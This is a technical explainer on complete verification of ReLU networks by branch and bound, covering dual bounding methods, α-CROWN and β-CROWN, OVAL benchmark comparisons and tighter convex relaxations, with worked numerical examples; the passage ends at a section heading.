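The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956, brings the corner formula back. It replaces L by a linear approximation at the current copies, finds the corner that minimises the approximation, and moves part of the way there. The linear approximation has the same form as the objective in q, with temporary prices pₖ = ρₖ + (ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ)/ηₖ. The full method is:

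1. Choose starting prices ρ, and set the copies to the minimisers of the blocks at those prices.
2. For each block k in turn, compute the temporary prices and find the block's minimiser c with the corner formula. Move the block's copies a fraction γ of the way to c.
3. Repeat step 2 a few times. Bunel and colleagues made two passes over the network.
4. Replace each ρₖ by ρₖ + (ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ)/ηₖ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then return q(ρ).

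Along the line from the current copies to c, L is a quadratic function of γ, so its lowest point has a formula:

γ = [ pₖ·(ẑᴮₖ − cᴮₖ) − pₖ₊₁·(ẑᴬₖ₊₁ − cᴬₖ₊₁) ] / [ ‖ẑᴮₖ − cᴮₖ‖²/ηₖ + ‖ẑᴬₖ₊₁ − cᴬₖ₊₁‖²/ηₖ₊₁ ],

cut off at 0 and 1. Block 0 has no ẑᴮ terms. For the last block pₙ is −1, and the output adds nothing to the denominator.

In the example, suppose a pass starts at the optimal multipliers (½, −½) with η = 2, block 0 at x = 2, neuron 1 at its corner (2, 2), and neuron 2 at (0, 0). The disagreement is (0, −1), so the temporary multipliers are (½, −1), for which block 0 has its minimum at x = −2. The formula gives γ = 2/16 = 1/8, which moves x from 2 to 1.5, where the squared disagreement (2 − x)² + (x − 1)² is smallest. Block 1 then uses the updated copies. Its temporary multipliers are (¾, −¾), for which neuron 1 has its minimum at the corner (−2, 0). Again γ = 1/8, so neuron 1 moves to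 (1.5, 1.75). With further passes at the same multipliers, x approaches 1 and neuron 1 approaches (1, 1.5), which is the solution of the linear program.

Updating one block at a time speeds up convergence because each block can respond to changes in the blocks before it. The user still has to choose η, and a larger value means smaller changes to the dual variables. The method can also add momentum, which carries part of the previous change into the next one. Bunel and colleagues used momentum when they tested the bounds separately, but not inside branch and bound.

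### Where to start and when to stop

Bound propagation corresponds to one choice of dual variables, so both methods can start from its result. In 2020 Bunel and colleagues started from Wong and Kolter's bound. De Palma and colleagues switched to CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds on ReLU networks.

A child subproblem can start from its parent's final Lagrange multipliers. A split only removes corners from a triangle, so with the same multipliers the child's bound is at least as high as the parent's. In the example, both children of the split on neuron 1 start at −0.25 if they inherit the multipliers (½, −½). The solver can then spend its iterations on what the split changed.

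Stopping early is safe because the method returns q(ρ), which is a valid lower bound for any ρ. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes this as keeping a dual feasible solution throughout. A method that works directly on the variables of the linear program lacks this guarantee. In the example, the point x = 0, z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 satisfies every constraint and has the value 0.25, but a solver that stopped there could not report 0.25 as a lower bound, since the program's minimum is −0.25. Similarly, the proximal method must finish by evaluating q, because the value of L at copies that only roughly minimise it may be too high to be a valid lower bound.

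The bound may fall from one iteration to the next, so a verifier could keep the highest value found and discard the subproblem as soon as any value is non-negative.

### Many subproblems on one GPU

Both algorithms consist mainly of the multiplications needed to evaluate q, which run efficiently in deep learning software. All subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in their intermediate bounds, splits and dual variables, so the software can process them together, like a batch of images during training.

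De Palma and colleagues' verifier takes the open subproblems with the lowest bounds, splits all of them, and bounds all the children in one batch. When it recomputes intermediate bounds, it also batches over the neurons of a layer, since each neuron's upper and lower bounds are separate problems. In their experiments, it ran up to 45,000 bounding computations at a time.

*GEAR* (2026) describes a solver that applies bound propagation to general nonlinear optimisation, and contrasts it with PDLP, a linear programming solver that also runs on GPUs. PDLP speeds up one large linear program, whereas GEAR bounds many small subproblems of the search tree in parallel.

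### Tightness for equal time

De Palma and colleagues first compared the bounds without branching. They used a convolutional network with 6,244 ReLUs, trained to resist perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, and computed bounds for perturbations of up to 12/255. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they bounded the difference between the correct class's score and each of the other nine scores. They measured how far each bound was from the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation, computed with Gurobi.

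An iteration takes the least time with the older dual by Dvijotham and colleagues, more with the supergradient method, and the most with the proximal method. De Palma and colleagues therefore chose each method's number of iterations so that all three took the same average time, and repeated the test for three time budgets.

The supergradient method gave consistently tighter bounds than the older dual. Both used Adam with the same settings, so the difference comes from the choice of dual. The proximal method's bounds were even tighter on average, but they varied more from image to image. On a network trained without a defence, the older dual did worse, and its bounds for some properties were still rather loose after 1,040 iterations.

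CROWN was much faster than any of these and gave far tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. The iterative methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN, but even a few iterations removed CROWN's loosest bounds. Gurobi gave the tightest bounds but was extremely slow. Its dual simplex method also produces a valid bound at every step, but each step takes so long that stopping early made the bounds much worse without noticeably saving time.

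*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) keeps the decomposition but replaces the separate intervals for the neurons of a layer with a zonotope, a shape that can represent how the neurons vary together. Exact minimisation over a block then becomes NP-hard, so the method splits the neurons into small groups, such as pairs, that it can handle quickly. It finds Lagrange multipliers with a faster version of the dual function, then evaluates a tighter but slower version once at the end. This works because any multipliers are valid for both versions. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from the triangle relaxation and take less time to compute.

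### The OVAL benchmark

A tighter bound is useful to a complete verifier only if it saves more time than it costs. To test this, De Palma and colleagues used a set of problems that they named OVAL, taken from a larger set by Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*. It has three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, all trained for robustness with Wong and Kolter's method:

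| Network | Convolutional layers | ReLUs | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3,172 | 100 |
| Wide | 2, with twice as many channels | 6,244 | 100 |
| Deep | 4 | 6,756 | 100 |

Each property concerns one image, one wrong class and one perturbation size. The verifier has an hour to decide whether any perturbation of that size can make the wrong class score higher than the correct one.

The perturbation size was set separately for each property, using a binary search to make the problem neither trivial nor hopeless for BaBSR, the 2020 verifier built on Gurobi. This makes the benchmark good for distinguishing between verifiers, but average times on it do not show how long verification takes for a typical image. CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep still appear, for example, in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*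 (2026).

### Changing only the bounding method

De Palma and colleagues kept BaBSR's branching rule and its method for intermediate bounds, and replaced only the method that computes each subproblem's final lower bound. They ran the proximal method for 100 iterations per subproblem, the supergradient method for 160 and the solver for the older dual for 260, so that all three took roughly equal time. All three started from the parent subproblem's Lagrange multipliers. The propagation baseline used the better of the bounds from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter's method. All four methods processed 300 subproblems at once on the Base network and 200 on the larger networks.

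Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties that timed out:

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,352 s; 7,014; 25% | 1,237 s; 2,737; 17% | 783 s; 848; 7% |
| Propagation | 2,418 s; 725,628; 66% | 3,043 s; 736,415; 84% | 2,055 s; 382,353; 53% |
| Older dual | 813 s; 135,686; 20% | 639 s; 73,592; 13% | 257 s; 21,929; 4% |
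| Supergradient | 776 s; 147,347; 19% | 562 s; 74,274; 12% | 229 s; 14,851; 3% |
| Proximal | 809 s; 166,478; 20% | 499 s; 80,704; 10% | 207 s; 18,140; 3% |

All three iterative dual methods were faster than Gurobi on every network. The proximal method cut Gurobi's average time by 40% on Base, 60% on Wide and 74% on Deep. The older dual achieved most of this gain without the decomposition. Compared with the older dual, the proximal method saved almost no time on Base and about a fifth on Wide and Deep.

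Each timeout counts as a full hour in these averages, so a single timeout among 100 properties adds 36 seconds. That is more than the supergradient method's 32-second lead over the proximal method on Base. Timeouts also hide part of the gain over Gurobi. On the Base properties that each method solved, the proximal method took about 110 seconds on average and Gurobi about 600.

The subproblem counts are also an unreliable measure of how tight the bounds are, because the averages appear to include runs that timed out, and a fast method gets through many more subproblems in an hour than a slow one. On Base, the proximal method went through 24 times as many subproblems as Gurobi, but it also processed them much faster. Dividing the averages gives about 200 subproblems a second for the proximal method and 5 for Gurobi.

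The 2020 experiments give a better idea of how much tightness the dual methods lose. Bunel and colleagues grouped 1,666 properties of the Base network by how long BaBSR with Gurobi took to solve them. "Easy" properties took under 800 seconds and "medium" ones between 800 and 2,400. Almost none of the runs in these two groups timed out, so the counts mostly describe finished proofs:

| Bounding method | Easy: time | Easy: subproblems | Medium: time | Medium: subproblems |
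|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 546 s | 580 | 1,370 s | 1,409 |
| Older dual | 112 s | 2,030 | 178 s | 4,275 |
| Supergradient | 85 s | 1,662 | 137 s | 3,773 |
| Proximal | 74 s | 1,378 | 130 s | 3,270 |

The search needed fewer subproblems when the bounds were tighter. With the proximal method, it needed about 2.3 times as many as with Gurobi, which solves each relaxation exactly, but it finished 7 to 11 times faster.

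### How much of the gain comes from the hardware

The dual methods ran on a GPU and Gurobi ran on CPU cores, so their speedups over Gurobi reflect both the algorithm and the hardware. In the 2020 test, Gurobi used one core and solved one subproblem at a time, and the proximal method was 4.3 times as fast on Base, 3.3 times on Wide and 7.8 times on Deep. In the later test, Gurobi used six cores and solved several subproblems in parallel, and the ratios fell to 1.7, 2.5 and 3.8. The later test also used fewer properties, so the extra cores may not explain the whole change.

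Bunel and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because being able to use a GPU is a large part of their methods' benefit. That is reasonable for someone choosing a verifier. But neither paper ran the dual methods on a CPU or a linear programming solver on a GPU, so the results do not show how much faster the dual methods would be on equal hardware. Comparisons among the dual methods don't have this problem, because those methods all ran on the same GPU and shared much of their code.

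Propagation also ran on the same GPU, but it did far worse than Gurobi. Its bounds are about a thousand times faster to compute than those of the iterative methods, yet on Base it handled only about 300 subproblems a second, compared with 200 for the proximal method. This is probably because BaBSR recomputes the intermediate bounds after every split, which takes the same time whichever method computes the final bound. Propagation therefore gained only a little speed in exchange for much looser bounds.

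De Palma and colleagues also point out that this kind of propagation cannot pass information from a parent subproblem to its children, because it computes its dual variables from scratch each time by a fixed rule. The iterative methods can adjust their dual variables to each new split.

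## How does bound propagation take account of splits?

Two extensions of CROWN give a verifier dual variables that it can adjust after a split. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues used in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes of the lower lines as variables. β-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, adds one more variable for every split. Both keep CROWN's backward pass, with small changes.

### CROWN's backward pass

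CROWN maintains an inequality f(x) ≥ A·z + c, where z holds the ReLU outputs of one layer, A is a row of coefficients and c is a constant. At the last hidden layer, A is Wₙ and c is bₙ. CROWN then moves the inequality back one layer at a time:

1. Replace each ReLU output z by a linear function of its input: ẑ for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. For an unstable neuron, use a lower line αẑ if its coefficient in A is positive, and the top edge of the triangle if it is negative.
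2. Replace ẑ by Wz + b, where z now holds the outputs of the previous layer. This step is exact.
3. Repeat until the inequality reaches the input.

One round turns A into ADW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes chosen in step 1. When the rounds reach the input, the inequality has the form f(x) ≥ a·x + c. If C is a box that extends ε from a centre x₀ along each coordinate, the minimum of the right-hand side is a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + c, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries.

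Step 1 needs bounds l and u on every hidden neuron. CROWN finds these with the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron as the network's output and working from the first layer to the last. A single backward pass can bound a whole layer if A starts as an identity matrix, with one row per neuron.

### Slopes as variables

In the running example, neuron 1 has a negative coefficient, so only the slope of neuron 2 is free. The inequality is

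f(x) ≥ 1.25 − (x + 2)/2 + 2α(x − 1) = 0.25 − 2α + (2α − ½)x,

and its minimum for x between −2 and 2 is

g(α) = 0.25 − 2α − 2|2α − ½|.

CROWN's rule sets α = 0, which gives g = −0.75. As α increases, g rises at a rate of 2 until α = ¼, where it reaches −0.25, the value of the linear program, and then falls at a rate of 6. One gradient step of size 1/8 from CROWN's slope therefore reaches the best slope.

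α-CROWN does this for all unstable neurons at once. Deep learning software computes the gradient of the bound with respect to every slope, and after each step the method moves any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so this is another anytime method. Without splits, and with the intermediate bounds held fixed, the best slopes give exactly the minimum of the triangle relaxation.

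Xu and colleagues took 100 gradient steps on the original problem and at most 10 on each later batch of subproblems. To test how much the optimisation contributed, they used the easy properties of the Base network and BaBSR's branching rule. BaBSR with its linear programming solver took 522 seconds on average. Propagation without optimised slopes took 587 seconds, even though it processed subproblems in large batches on a GPU. With optimised slopes, propagation averaged 94 seconds when it processed one split at a time and 12 seconds when it processed large batches.

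The method was still much faster than BaBSR on a single processor core without a GPU, so the GPU does not explain the whole gain.

### How a split can make the bound worse

When a verifier splits a neuron, α-CROWN sets that neuron's l or u to zero. The neuron then counts as active or inactive, and step 1 no longer relaxes it. This is sometimes enough to verify a child. If the verifier makes neuron 1 of the example active, the inequality becomes f(x) ≥ 1.25 − x + 2α(x − 1). Setting α = ½ gives f(x) ≥ 0.25, which proves the property for that child.

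Now suppose the verifier splits neuron 2 instead and considers the active child, where x ≥ 1. The intermediate bounds of neuron 1 stay at [−2, 2]. With z₂ = x − 1, the inequality is

f(x) ≥ 1.25 − (x + 2)/2 + 2(x − 1) = −1.75 + 1.5x.

For x ≥ 1 the right-hand side is at least −0.25. Propagation, however, minimises it over the whole input interval and returns −4.75, far below the parent's bound of −0.25. This minimum is at x = −2, an input that the split excluded. The child's bound is worse because making the neuron active fixes its slope at 1, which is a poor slope for the full interval, and the method does not use the constraint x ≥ 1. A verifier can keep the parent's bound for the child, but then the split has not improved the bound.

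More splits may not help, because propagation also fails to detect contradictions between them. Xu and colleagues proved this with two identical neurons, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is always zero. But if the verifier makes one neuron active and the other inactive, propagation returns a lower bound of −1, and no unstable ReLU remains to split.

Checking such fully split subproblems with a linear program is enough to restore completeness. In practice, Xu and colleagues called the linear programming solver earlier, once the list of open subproblems reached 12,000. If the solver settled a subproblem, they also tried its parent, because settling the parent would remove all its descendants.

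### One multiplier for each split

β-CROWN brings the split constraints into the backward pass with Lagrange multipliers. Each split gets a multiplier β ≥ 0, and the method adds a term to the inequality between steps 1 and 2:

- for a split with ẑ ≥ 0, it adds −βẑ;
- for a split with ẑ ≤ 0, it adds +βẑ.

The added term is zero or negative on every input that obeys the split, so by weak duality the bound stays valid. On inputs that violate the split, the term can raise the right-hand side, which makes the final minimisation less likely to select those inputs.

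The backward rule changes from ADW to (AD + βᵀS)W, where S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for a neuron split to its active side, +1 for one split to its inactive side, and 0 for any other neuron. Step 2 carries the new term back with the rest of the inequality. A split in a deep layer therefore changes the coefficients of earlier layers, and may change whether an earlier unstable neuron uses its upper or lower line. With the multipliers β fixed, the pass takes about as much computation as CROWN's, and setting β to zero gives CROWN's bound.

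In the active child of neuron 2, the added term is −β(x − 1):

f(x) ≥ −1.75 + 1.5x − β(x − 1) = β − 1.75 + (1.5 − β)x.

The minimum over the full interval is β − 1.75 − 2|1.5 − β|. It is −4.75 at β = 0, −1.75 at β = 1, and −0.25 at β = 1.5. At β = 1.5, x drops out of the inequality, so minimising over inputs the split excludes no longer affects the bound. A larger multiplier lowers the bound, for example to −1.75 at β = 3.

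Wang and colleagues optimise the slopes α and the split multipliers β together. In their experiments they used 20 iterations of Adam, with a starting step size of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β.

### The link to linear programming

The bound of −0.25 is also the minimum of the linear program for this child, with neuron 1 still relaxed over [−2, 2]. Wang and colleagues proved that, in general, if the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β give exactly the minimum of the triangle relaxation with all split constraints included.

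The proof takes the dual of the linear program and shows that the dual variables follow β-CROWN's backward rule. The lower side of each triangle consists of two constraints, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ, and each has a multiplier in the dual. The slope α is the multiplier of z ≥ ẑ divided by the sum of the two. At the root of the example, z₂ has coefficient 2 and the best slope is ¼, so the multiplier is ½ for z₂ ≥ x − 1 and 1.5 for z₂ ≥ 0. β is the multiplier of the split constraint.

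The theorem concerns the best possible values, which a few gradient steps may not find. With several hidden layers, slopes from different layers multiply one another, and gradient ascent can fail to reach the best combination. Any permitted values still give a valid bound, though it may be looser.

### Detecting impossible subproblems

The child with neuron 2 active still has a negative bound, so the verifier splits neuron 1 as well. If both neurons are active, f(x) = x − 0.75. Propagation without multipliers returns −2.75, at x = −2. A multiplier of 1 on the constraint x ≥ 1 gives

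x − 0.75 − (x − 1) = 0.25,

which is the exact minimum.

In the other case neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active, which requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. With β₁ and β₂ for these constraints, the inequality becomes

f(x) ≥ 1.25 + 2(x − 1) + β₁x − β₂(x − 1) = β₂ − 0.75 + (2 + β₁ − β₂)x.

If β₂ = β₁ + 2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.25 + β₁, which grows without limit as β₁ increases.

| Splits | Bound with β = 0 | Bound with the best β |
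|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 active | −4.75 | −0.25 |
| Both neurons active | −2.75 | 0.25 |
| Neuron 1 inactive, neuron 2 active | −4.75 | no upper limit |

As with the decomposition, the verifier doesn't have to test separately for contradictions. It can discard this subproblem as soon as the bound is non-negative, which already happens at β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 2.

If the optimisation stops too early, the verifier may miss a contradiction and keep an empty subproblem open, which wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. To prove completeness, Wang and colleagues consider a subproblem in which every unstable ReLU has been split. Only the β variables remain, and the bound is concave in them, so gradient ascent with a suitable step-size search approaches the best value. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without a linear programming solver. Most real runs finish or time out before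 they reach a fully split subproblem.

### Intermediate bounds as variables

The equivalence with linear programming assumes fixed intermediate bounds, but these bounds also come from backward passes with slopes of their own. If a verifier optimises those slopes too, it can get a tighter final bound than a linear program that uses the original intermediate bounds.

The running example has only one hidden layer, so suppose its output feeds a third ReLU, z₃ = ReLU(f(x)), and we want an upper bound on z₃. CROWN's fixed slopes bound this neuron's input between −0.75 and 3.25. Optimised slopes, ¼ on neuron 2 for the lower bound and ½ on neuron 1 for the upper bound, tighten these bounds to −0.25 and 2.25. The triangle's area falls from about 1.22 to 0.28.

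In a linear program built on CROWN's interval, the earlier constraints limit f(x) to at most 2.25. At that value, the top edge of the wider triangle has height 3.25 × (2.25 + 0.75)/4, so the program's upper bound on z₃ is about 2.44. The narrower triangle gives a bound of 2.25, and the true maximum is 1.25.

A linear programming solver can't optimise the intermediate bounds l and u along with the other variables, because they appear in the slope of the triangle's top edge and would make the problem nonlinear. Computing each one beforehand with a separate linear program would give bounds at least as tight as α-CROWN's, but is too slow for large networks. On one problem, Xu and colleagues show that their optimised bound soon became tighter than the bound from a linear program built on CROWN's intermediate bounds. When they rebuilt the program with the optimised intermediate bounds, its result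 was slightly tighter still.

If each hidden neuron's bounds were optimised separately, with their own slopes for all earlier layers, a network with L layers of d neurons would need on the order of L²d² variables. Xu and colleagues used one set of slopes for all bounds, which reduces the total to order Ld. Wang and colleagues shared variables only among neurons in the same layer, for a total of order L²d. These variables include multipliers only for splits in earlier layers, so a split on neuron 2 does not tighten the bounds of neuron 1, which is in the same layer, even though x ≥ 1 would show that neuron 1 is active.

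In most of their complete-verification runs, Wang and colleagues optimised the intermediate bounds only once, before the first split. After that they updated only the bounds of the neurons they split, because recomputing the rest took too long. Inside the search tree, β-CROWN therefore approximated a linear program with fixed intermediate bounds, though these were better than the ones earlier verifiers usually had.

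### The same relaxation in other variables

Given the same intermediate bounds, β-CROWN and Lagrangian decomposition have the same best bound. The decomposition's ρ is still β-CROWN's coefficient of ẑ with its sign reversed, even when that coefficient includes β.

At the root of the example, the best ρ was (½, −½). In the child where neuron 2 is active, the slope is 1 and β is 1.5, so the coefficient of ẑ₂ is 2 − 1.5 = ½. The split has changed the α and β variables, but the best ρ is still (½, −½).

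In the decomposition, the child can therefore inherit its parent's Lagrange multipliers and start with a bound of −0.25. β-CROWN drops the neuron's slope and introduces a new multiplier. If this multiplier starts at zero, it has to rise to 1.5 to reach the same bound.

In return, β-CROWN has fewer variables to optimize. An unstable neuron has a free slope α only when its coefficient is positive, a split neuron has one multiplier β, and the backward rule determines the remaining Lagrange multipliers. In the example, the root has two Lagrange multipliers but only one useful slope. The α and β variables can therefore produce only some of the possible multiplier values, but by the equivalence theorem these always include a best choice.

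The decomposition's dual function q(ρ) has the advantage of being concave, so every local maximum is global. This may not be true of the bound as a function of several layers of slopes. But Wang and colleagues argue that the decomposition converges too slowly, typically needing hundreds of iterations while their method uses 20, and that it cannot easily optimise intermediate bounds at the same time.

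### Results with the same branching rule

Verifiers often differ in both their bounding method and their choice of which neuron to split. Wang and colleagues report results on the OVAL benchmark for three GPU methods that all use BaBSR's branching rule. One of them is *Fast and Complete*, whose experiments used this rule throughout. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties that timed out after an hour:

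| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition (proximal) | 808 s; 195,480; 20% | 506 s; 74,203; 10% | 266 s; 12,723; 4% |
| α-CROWN with linear programming checks | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6 s; 205; 0% |

Excluding timeouts, the average times on Base are about 110 seconds for the decomposition, 100 for α-CROWN and 11 for β-CROWN. β-CROWN also solved more properties, so its average probably includes harder ones.

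Much of β-CROWN's lead on Base came from speed, as it processed about 2,250 subproblems a second, compared with about 240 for the decomposition. On Deep, β-CROWN needed only 205 subproblems on average. The decomposition averaged far more, though this may be largely because it timed out on four properties.

Both methods used the same branching rule, but the hardware may differ, because Wang and colleagues took the older results from the papers' own authors and ran β-CROWN on a recent GPU, an RTX 3090. They also kept most intermediate bounds fixed after the root, while the decomposition's BaBSR configuration recomputed them after every split. This change alone could explain a large difference in speed. The ratio of 808 to 226 seconds therefore reflects several changes, including the split multipliers.

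Xu and colleagues compared α-CROWN with the decomposition on equal hardware, one processor core and one GPU. On the hard properties of Base, α-CROWN took 634 seconds and the decomposition took 628. α-CROWN was faster on Wide, at 375 seconds against 511, and much faster on Deep, at 82 against 230. Intermediate bounds pass through more layers in Deep, so optimising them may help more there. Slope optimisation was already competitive, even though it could not use the split constraints without split multipliers.

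### Current implementations

Wang and colleagues' code became α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2021 competition. It computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, a Python library that NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, also uses. The library applies the backward pass to general computation graphs, including networks whose layers branch and rejoin.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a C++ bound propagator for verifiers not written in Python. Luna supports interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN, but its listed methods don't include β-CROWN. A complete verifier that uses Luna and splits ReLUs would have to add β-CROWN's split multipliers or another way of detecting contradictions.

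Luna keeps separate slopes for each backward pass and optimises all of them for the final output bound. An optimisation step can therefore loosen an intermediate bound if that helps the output bound at that step, and the looser bound may then make more neurons unstable. LeCates and Wu prevent this by always using the tightest intermediate bound found so far. Luna computes gradients as if it had used the new bound, so the slopes that produced a temporarily loose bound can still improve.

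They compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from the 2025 competition, with 20 iterations for both tools. Without a GPU and with a limit of five minutes per problem, Luna finished computing bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 problems, and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five benchmarks, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. With a GPU, both tools finished every problem, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast.

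Part of this lead probably comes from start-up time. In the tests without a GPU, auto_LiRPA averaged at least 5.1 seconds on every benchmark, even with tiny networks that Luna handled in half a second. A branch-and-bound verifier starts its bounding library once and uses it for thousands of subproblems, so it would gain little from a faster start. But on the large CIFAR-100 image networks, Luna took 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA took 137 on the problems that both finished, a gap too large for start-up time to explain.

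In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extend the backward pass from single networks to systems in which a neural network repeatedly steers a physical process, such as a vehicle. They unroll the controller and the equations of motion over several time steps into one graph, and bound each nonlinear equation between two linear functions with adjustable slopes. Their branch-and-bound algorithm can split a ReLU in the controller or divide the range of a physical variable, which tightens the linear bounds on the motion.

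## When is a relaxation tighter than the triangle worth its cost?

Methods that relax each ReLU separately, as a function of its single scalar input, cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation when the splits and intermediate bounds are fixed. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

How loose the triangle relaxation is depends heavily on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues tested small MNIST networks with perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network trained on adversarial examples, an exact solver limited to an hour per problem placed the error rate under attack between 16% and 34%, while the triangle relaxation guaranteed only that it was at most 62%. For a network of the same shape trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the exact rate was 14.5%, and the triangle relaxation guaranteed at most 17.2%.

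Instead of splitting, a verifier can relax more of the network at once: a neuron together with all its inputs, several neurons together, or the products of neurons' values. These relaxations give tighter bounds but take longer to compute, and the verifier could use that time to split more neurons.

### A neuron together with its inputs

A neuron outside the running example, y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1), has inputs v₁ and v₂ between 0 and 1. The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the top edge of the triangle is y ≤ (v₁ + v₂)/2. At v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows values up to ½.

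Since v₂ is at most 1, v₁ + v₂ − 1 is at most v₁, so y ≤ v₁. By the same argument, y ≤ v₂. At the point above, these two inequalities leave only y = 0. The top edge of the triangle is the average of the two inequalities. It depends only on the sum v₁ + v₂, so it cannot express either inequality alone.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues generalised this idea in 2020. Their formulation gives each neuron a switch δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Let Lⱼ be the end of input j's range that makes wⱼvⱼ smallest, and Uⱼ the end that makes it largest. For every subset I of the inputs, the neuron satisfies

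y ≤ Σ (j in I) wⱼ(vⱼ − (1 − δ)Lⱼ) + δ·[ b + Σ (j not in I) wⱼUⱼ ].

If δ = 1, the right-hand side is the ReLU's input with every vⱼ outside I replaced by the value that makes the input largest, so it is at least y. If δ = 0, the output is 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of non-negative terms. The relaxation lets δ take any value between 0 and 1.

In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues eliminated the switch and proved that the remaining inequalities describe the tightest convex relaxation of a neuron whose inputs range over a box. The gap between this relaxation and the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially. A neuron with 10 inputs may need 1,260 inequalities, and one with 100 inputs may need about 5 × 10³⁰.

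A neuron with one input needs only one upper inequality, the top edge of the triangle. Both neurons in the running example have x as their only input, so these constraints leave the example's bound at −0.25.

### Finding the most violated constraint

Given values for v, y and δ, a verifier can find the most violated constraint without listing all the subsets. This is the constraint whose subset I gives the smallest right-hand side. Each input contributes wⱼ(vⱼ − (1 − δ)Lⱼ) if it is in I and δwⱼUⱼ if it is not, regardless of the other inputs, so the verifier can take the smaller of the two for each input.

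In the two-input example, the triangle allows the point v = (1, 0), y = ½, with δ = ½. Input 1 contributes 1 if it is in the subset and ½ if it is not, so it stays out. Input 2 contributes 0 if it is in the subset and ½ if it is not, so it goes in. The resulting constraint is y ≤ 0 + ½(−1 + 1) = 0, which the point violates by ½.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two incomplete verifiers on this search. OptC2V solves the triangle's linear program, then runs three rounds of adding the most violated inequality for each neuron and solving again. FastC2V uses bound propagation instead. After one backward pass, it reconstructs the values of all neurons, replaces the upper line of each neuron whose values violate a tighter inequality, and runs the pass again. The table gives how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified and its average time per image. DeepPoly uses the same lines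 as CROWN.

| Method | MNIST 6×100 | MNIST 9×200 | MNIST ConvBig | CIFAR-10 ConvSmall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160; 0.7 s | 259; 5.6 s | 652; 7.4 s | 359; 2.8 s |
| FastC2V | 279; 8.7 s | 392; 57 s | 691; 16 s | 390; 15 s |
| Triangle linear program | 201; 51 s | 307; 2,825 s | 743; 25 s | 373; 38 s |
| OptC2V | 429; 137 s | 528; 3,451 s | 771; 102 s | 398; 105 s |
| Images with no attack found | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

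FastC2V verified more images than the triangle's linear program on six of the seven networks in the full test, and in less time. It keeps only one upper and one lower line per neuron, so one well-chosen inequality often helped more than the complete triangle. The gains were largest on networks trained without any defence, such as the two fully connected networks in the table.

### Pricing a few constraints at a time

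OptC2V still depends on a linear programming solver. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) develops dual solvers that handle the same relaxation on a GPU. Lagrangian decomposition does not suit this relaxation, because minimising over a block would mean solving a linear program with exponentially many constraints instead of comparing the triangle's three corners. The solvers therefore move every constraint except the variables' ranges into the objective, each weighted by a multiplier. The minimiser then sets each hidden variable to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

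This dual has one multiplier for each of the exponentially many constraints. The Active Set solver leaves almost all of them at zero:

1. Start with the multipliers of the triangle relaxation and improve them with Adam.
2. Take the values that minimise the objective at the current prices, and find each neuron's most violated constraint.
3. Give these constraints multipliers, starting from zero, and continue with Adam.
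4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at fixed intervals.

A multiplier can be zero, so the bound is valid throughout. The bound's slope with respect to an unused multiplier equals the violation of its constraint, so step 2 picks the multipliers that would improve the bound fastest at first. In the tests of bounds without branching, De Palma and colleagues added at most seven constraints per neuron. After 600 iterations, Active Set gave tighter bounds on average than Gurobi with one added constraint per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time.

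Active Set needs more memory with each added constraint. A second solver, Saddle Point, stores only a few sums per neuron, because the multipliers enter the objective only through these sums. It updates them with Frank–Wolfe steps, each of which involves only one constraint per neuron. The steps require a cap on the sum of each neuron's multipliers, and a cap that is too low loosens the bound.

The new constraints also have to be combined with the triangle constraints, because they use the range of each input separately, and those ranges alone imply only interval bounds on ẑ. De Palma and colleagues give an example where dropping tighter known values of l and u makes the new relaxation looser than the triangle.

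### What the tighter bound gained inside branch and bound

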